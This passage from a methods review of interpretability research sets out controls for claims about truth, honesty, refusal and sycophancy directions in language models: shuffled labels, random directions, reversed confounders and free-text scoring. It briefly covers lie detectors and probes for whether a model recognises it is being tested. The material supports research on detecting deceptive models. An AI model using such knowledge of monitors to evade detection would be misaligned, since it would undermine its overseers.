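Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a random disturbance reverses 10% of its decisions. Eight refusals become answers and two answers become refusals, so the refusal rate falls from 80% to 74%. If the test includes only the 80 requests that the model originally refused, the rate falls from 100% to 90%. Filtering increases the apparent effect from 6 percentage points to 10, although the disturbance is unrelated to refusal.

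Joad and colleagues selected the prompts for their steering test differently. Of the 200 prompts, 50 were harmful prompts the model had wrongly answered and 50 were harmless prompts it had wrongly refused, so accuracy without steering was 50% by construction. In Gemma, steering at the lowest strength along any of the 11 directions raised accuracy to between 82.5% and 87%. It also reduced refusal of harmless requests from 50% to between 20% and 29%, although steering towards refusal should increase it.

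A likely explanation is that many of the selected errors were unusual for the model, so even a small disturbance returned it to its normal behaviour. Comparisons between the 11 directions are less affected because all of them were tested on the same prompts. But the improvement over the unsteered model is weak evidence about the directions.

Zhang and colleagues also selected prompts by how often the model refused them, keeping 321 of 1,353 for one experiment. They then generated new replies to the unmodified prompts at the same time as replies to the modified ones. Any regression to the mean would affect both sets of replies, so it can't explain the difference between them.

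## Controls that a concept direction claim should meet

Researchers who report an honesty direction may mean that a probe can detect dishonest replies, that adding the direction makes a model more honest, or that the model itself encodes honesty along it. Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence a study needs depends on the kind of claim it makes. For concept directions, the claims and controls match up as follows:

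| Claim | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| Detection: a probe flags the concept | Simple predictors, shuffled labels, reversed confounders |
| Control: adding the direction changes the behaviour | Random and opposite directions, free text beside fixed answers, reversed confounders |
| Representation: the model encodes the concept along this direction and uses it | All of these, plus ablation and a comparison with other directions and non-linear probes |

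Every claim also needs choices fixed in advance and separate results for subgroups.

Each claim about a direction needs its own evidence, as Sadeghi and Becker showed for detection and steering. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* reports a similar difference between the two in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using pairs of everyday situations in which one is more pleasant than the other. A linear probe identified the more pleasant situation most accurately, at about 83%, but in later layers it steered the model significantly worse than the other directions did.

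### Predictors that don't use the direction

This control guards against the flaw that Linzen exposed with ONLY-B, a good score that doesn't depend on the direction at all. It needs at least three rival predictors:

- **Text only.** A classifier that reads the words of each example, trained on the same labelled examples as the probe.
- **Likelihood.** The probability of the wording, the total probability of the answer in any wording, and the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.
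- **Prompt only.** A classifier that reads everything before the reply and nothing after it.

A probe can predict better than each rival source of information and still add nothing, if it only combines them. Researchers should therefore train one predictor on all the rival sources and a second on those sources plus the probe's score. The probe passes if the second predictor does better on new examples by more than sampling error.

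Earlier sections gave an example of each problem: the word counter in AxBench (steering), the wrong-answer probes of Yu and colleagues (true and false answers), and the persona instructions of von Klinski and colleagues (lie detectors). A probe that only matches a text classifier may still be worth using because it takes so little compute to run, but its score is not evidence of an internal truth direction.

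### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also do well because it has learned the task from its training examples, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for probes that label words with one of 45 parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" counted as an adverb. The model has no reason to encode these invented tags, so a probe can only memorise them. This is a control task, and the gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

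selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results, in per cent, for ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network was as accurate as the linear probe, but it could have got most of its score by memorising words. Probes on the first layer look slightly more accurate but less selective than probes on the second, perhaps because they can identify individual words more easily.

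Truth labels belong to statements, not words, so a truth probe needs a control task that preserves whatever else the probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For a truth probe, researchers could shuffle labels within each topic, persona or prompt template.

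The shuffled runs should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, as Vicidomini's did in the section on true and false answers. They should also score the probe on new examples, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 training examples. The probe trained on the real labels passes if it scores higher than at least 99% of the shuffled runs. If the claim is that matched pairs differ in a constant direction, the comparison should be with permuted pairs, as in the corrected analogy test.

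The accuracy of random directions gives another chance level for detectors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses this control for a probe of whether a model recognises a test. This chance level isn't always 50%, and in the data on pleasant situations it was about 60%. The excess is probably partly because the researchers pointed every direction towards the pleasant sentences, which raises the average accuracy of even meaningless directions above 50%.

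### Random concepts

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. They measured the share of zebra photos for which a small push along the resulting direction raised the "zebra" score. But using random images in place of the striped ones also produces a direction, and the same share can be computed for it.

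Their remedy was to retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. A concept passed if a t-test showed its average share differed from 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that this test had a false positive rate of 100%, compared with 0% for a test that permuted the labels, because the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. More runs make this worse by shrinking the standard error. If the share varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error after 500 runs is 0.1/√500, or 0.0045. An average share of 0.52 would then be more than four standard errors from 0.5, although a meaningless direction could easily score 0.52.

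*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a test that compares the concept's average with the average for random concepts, which at least measures the chance level instead of assuming it. For a claim about one honesty direction, it is safer to build many directions from random sets of text and count how many do as well as the real one.

### Test sets where truth runs against a confounder

Shuffling labels can't show whether a probe detects the wrong property, because it breaks the link between activations and every property at once. To test for this, researchers need to list the properties that correlate with truth in their training data, such as likelihood, compliance and agreement with the user, and build a test set for each in which true answers lack that property.

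A probe that follows only truth keeps its usual AUROC on such a set, while the AUROC of a probe that follows only the confounder reverses, for example from 0.95 to 0.05. A score near 0.5 means that the influences of truth and the confounder roughly cancel. To support a claim about truth, the score should stay close to its usual value. At least one reversed set should test a confounder that the training data did not already correct for, as the shared personas of von Klinski and colleagues did.

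Steering tests also need controls that separate the intended concept from similar ones. Luo and colleagues tested directions meant to make models put facts before the user's opinion. They gave each factual question twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In all four combinations of model and score, steering increased the model's preference for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it reduced that preference when the user was right. A direction for contradicting users would have had both effects, and a test with only mistaken users would have missed the second.

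Nobody can list every confounder, but researchers can measure how much a result changes when the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias. In a second dataset, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect of gender or writing style beyond that of paraphrasing.

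The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. The same baseline would suit truth probes. Replacing "France" with "Peru" in "Paris is in France" should lower the probe's score more than an equally long edit that leaves the statement true.

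### Random directions and the opposite direction

To rule out that any push of the same size would have worked, researchers should steer with many random directions, on the same prompts and at the same layer. If k of B random directions do at least as well as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

The 1 counts the real direction as one of the draws, so p can never be 0. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099, which is just under a threshold of 0.01 but too high if there are several comparisons. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three families of directions. With 100 directions in each family, correcting for three comparisons would have raised the lowest possible p to 3/101, or 0.03, so they used 320 in each.

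Matching the length of the push isn't enough. An ordinary random direction spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, including many in which activations hardly vary and which may not matter to the model. A covariance-matched direction follows the activations' own pattern of variation:

r = Σ^½ z, rescaled to the length of the real vector

Here z is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. Suppose activations have two components, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. On average, an ordinary random direction has half its squared length on the second component, while a covariance-matched one lies almost entirely along the first. Gao and colleagues used ten such directions as controls. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) also uses the difference between two real activations, which reflects how activations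 vary without requiring an estimate of Σ.

A direction passes if it beats at least 99% of the random directions of each kind and if subtracting it moves the behaviour the other way. The vector tested by Luo and colleagues clearly met the second condition, with an effect of +4.23 when added and −3.90 when subtracted. But passing doesn't make a direction unique. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with that vector had, on average, 73% of its effect.

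### Free text beside fixed answers

Scores for fixed answers can hide how the model usually replies, so researchers should also let the steered model reply freely to the same questions. They should have a judge rate these replies, after checking the judge against human raters.

Fixed-answer and free-text scores can disagree in either direction. When Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama-2 models, the refusal vector strongly raised the fixed-answer score but had no clear effect on free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the fixed-answer score but made free-text replies more sycophantic. Their judges agreed closely with human ratings (r = 0.93), so poor judging is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

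Researchers should also count the prompts they drop. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared free replies in sets of three: unsteered, steered towards a behaviour and steered away from it. It excluded 12 of 288 sets, or 4%, because a reply never ended. All 12 came from one model, and seven involved steering away from refusal. Each model had 24 prompts per behaviour, so those seven sets were 29% of that model's refusal test.

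A control claim passes if both scores move in the expected direction and the conclusion still holds when every dropped prompt counts as a failure. If only the fixed-answer score moves, the claim should be limited to choices between fixed answers.

### Choices fixed in advance and results for subgroups

The layer, token, steering strength, judge and threshold can all change a result, as earlier sections showed. Researchers should make these choices on one set of examples, record them, and run the final test once on a separate set.

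*How Far Can You Steer?* retests steering settings on new examples for seven behaviours in four models. The average steering gain barely changed, from 0.125 on the examples used for selection to 0.124 on new ones. But of 24 settings that had seemed to lower scores by no more than 1 percentage point on any of three benchmarks, only 9 met that limit on new questions and still steered the behaviour. Some of the failures are explained by the limit having been applied to the lower end of a confidence interval.

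A rule can also pick an unsuitable setting. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out training data. This rule would have given layers 4 and 5 for two older probes, so they used a separate dataset to choose later layers and also reported the results for the early ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* adds a second way of reading the activations for one model whose probe was near chance in most layers. Such exceptions do little harm if readers can see both results.

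The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of layer. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies from experiments in which narrow training had made a model behave badly in other contexts. The share of misaligned replies ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned.

A paper should report its final scores separately for each topic, prompt template and kind of lie, because pooling them made detectors look better or worse, as the section on lie detectors describes. A general claim passes only if the score for the weakest subgroup is clearly above chance. Otherwise, the paper should name the subgroups for which the claim holds.

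### Non-linear probes and other directions

A linear probe may succeed even when most of the information about a concept is not encoded linearly. To test this, researchers can train a small neural network on the same activations and examples. If the network does no better than the linear probe on new kinds of text, that supports the claim that the information is linear. If it does better, it may only have memorised more, so researchers also need to measure its selectivity.

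Researchers can test whether a concept has only one direction by removing that direction and training a new probe on what is left. In the experiment on pleasant situations, removing the linear probe's direction made no noticeable difference to a new classifier, while removing the difference in means destroyed most of the information. The imaginary model with statements about Paris and copper shows why. Ablating its difference in means makes the true and false statements identical within each topic, but ablating the probe's direction, (1, −1), turns the Paris statements into (4.5, 4.5) and (3.5, 3.5), which still differ.

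The new classifier needs different training examples from those used to compute the difference in means. When the researchers reused the same examples, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as theory predicts. Accuracy stayed higher with separate examples, so some information had survived.

A claim to have found *the* truth direction passes if new probes fall to chance after that direction is removed and no perpendicular direction steers the model equally well. Few directions are likely to meet this standard, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed with refusal cones that even a strong direction may not. A claim to have found *a* truth direction doesn't need to meet this standard.

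### An invented case

Suppose a team reports an honesty direction in a chat model but suspects that its probe may detect compliance with instructions instead. All numbers in this example are invented. The steering score is the percentage of honest answers. The team also tried 100 random directions, and their effects on the score had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
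|---|---|---|
| The probe separates honest from dishonest replies like those in its training data | AUROC of 0.95 | Survives |
| The probe detects something that text and likelihood miss | 0.95, against 0.80 for text only and 0.90 for likelihood | Plausible, but needs a combined baseline |
| The probe detects dishonesty when honest replies break the instructions | 0.45 on the reversed set | Fails |
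| Adding the direction changes the answers more than a random push | +20 points, against an average of +6; no random direction reached +20 | Survives |
| The model represents honesty along this direction | All of the above | Not supported |

The strength of the evidence for the lead over likelihood depends on the size of the test. If the two scores make independent errors, the gap of 0.05 is about four standard errors with 500 honest and 500 dishonest replies, but only 1.3 with 50 of each.

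The probe could respond to honesty and still have an AUROC of 0.45 when honesty and compliance conflict. Suppose honesty and compliance shift its score by fixed amounts h and c, and the rest is normally distributed noise. With suitable units, the AUROC is Φ(h + c) when the two agree and Φ(h − c) when they conflict, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.45 then give h + c = 1.64 and h − c = −0.13, so h = 0.76 and c = 0.89. Under these assumptions, compliance affects the score slightly more than honesty does. If every reply were equally compliant, the AUROC would be Φ(0.76), or 0.78.

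For steering, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The random directions account for 6 of the 20 points, which leaves 14 for this direction. These figures hold only if the team chose the layer and strength beforehand. If they tried 20 independent settings and kept the best, a meaningless direction would have an 18% chance of reaching p = 0.01. Steering may also have made the model more compliant, which would produce more honest answers wherever the prompt calls for honesty. Steering on prompts that tell the model to lie would separate the two effects. The team has yet to test subtracting the direction or to score free text.

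### Objections to the controls

**Some controls may be too strict.** A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, as Yang and colleagues accept, and this raises the bar for a real effect. Steering directions made by reversing pairs at random can stay close to the original. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of their cosines with the original is roughly

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

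where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and u is the average difference, rescaled to length 1. In their main test A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them won't solve the problem. Publishing the cosines lets readers judge how demanding the comparison was.

Researchers should also try each control on an effect they know to be real. Otherwise, failing the control is weak evidence that a direction is meaningless, because the control might be one that nothing can pass. Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases in one model, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Their method also detected a small bias in biographies. Making a person female lowered the log odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although it rarely changed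 the model's choice. Luo and colleagues found that a vector for switching from English to French passed all their comparisons in two models.

**Some controls may be too weak.** *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best way to solve that task is to memorise words. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels with the help of the activations, which depends less on the probe's settings. These objections are good reasons not to rely on selectivity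 alone, but they matter less for linear truth probes, whose main weakness is confounders rather than memorisation.

**Running all the controls takes a lot of compute, mostly for steering.** Once researchers have stored the activations, they can use shuffled labels, control tasks and permuted pairs without running the model again. Steering with 100 random directions on 500 prompts requires 50,000 replies. Fixed answers take less compute to score because the model doesn't have to write a reply, so a team could use all 100 directions there and 19 in free text, where the lowest possible p would be 1/20, or 0.05. It also makes sense to start with the tests that need the least compute. In the invented case, the reversed set would have ruled out the broad claim about honesty before the team steered the model.
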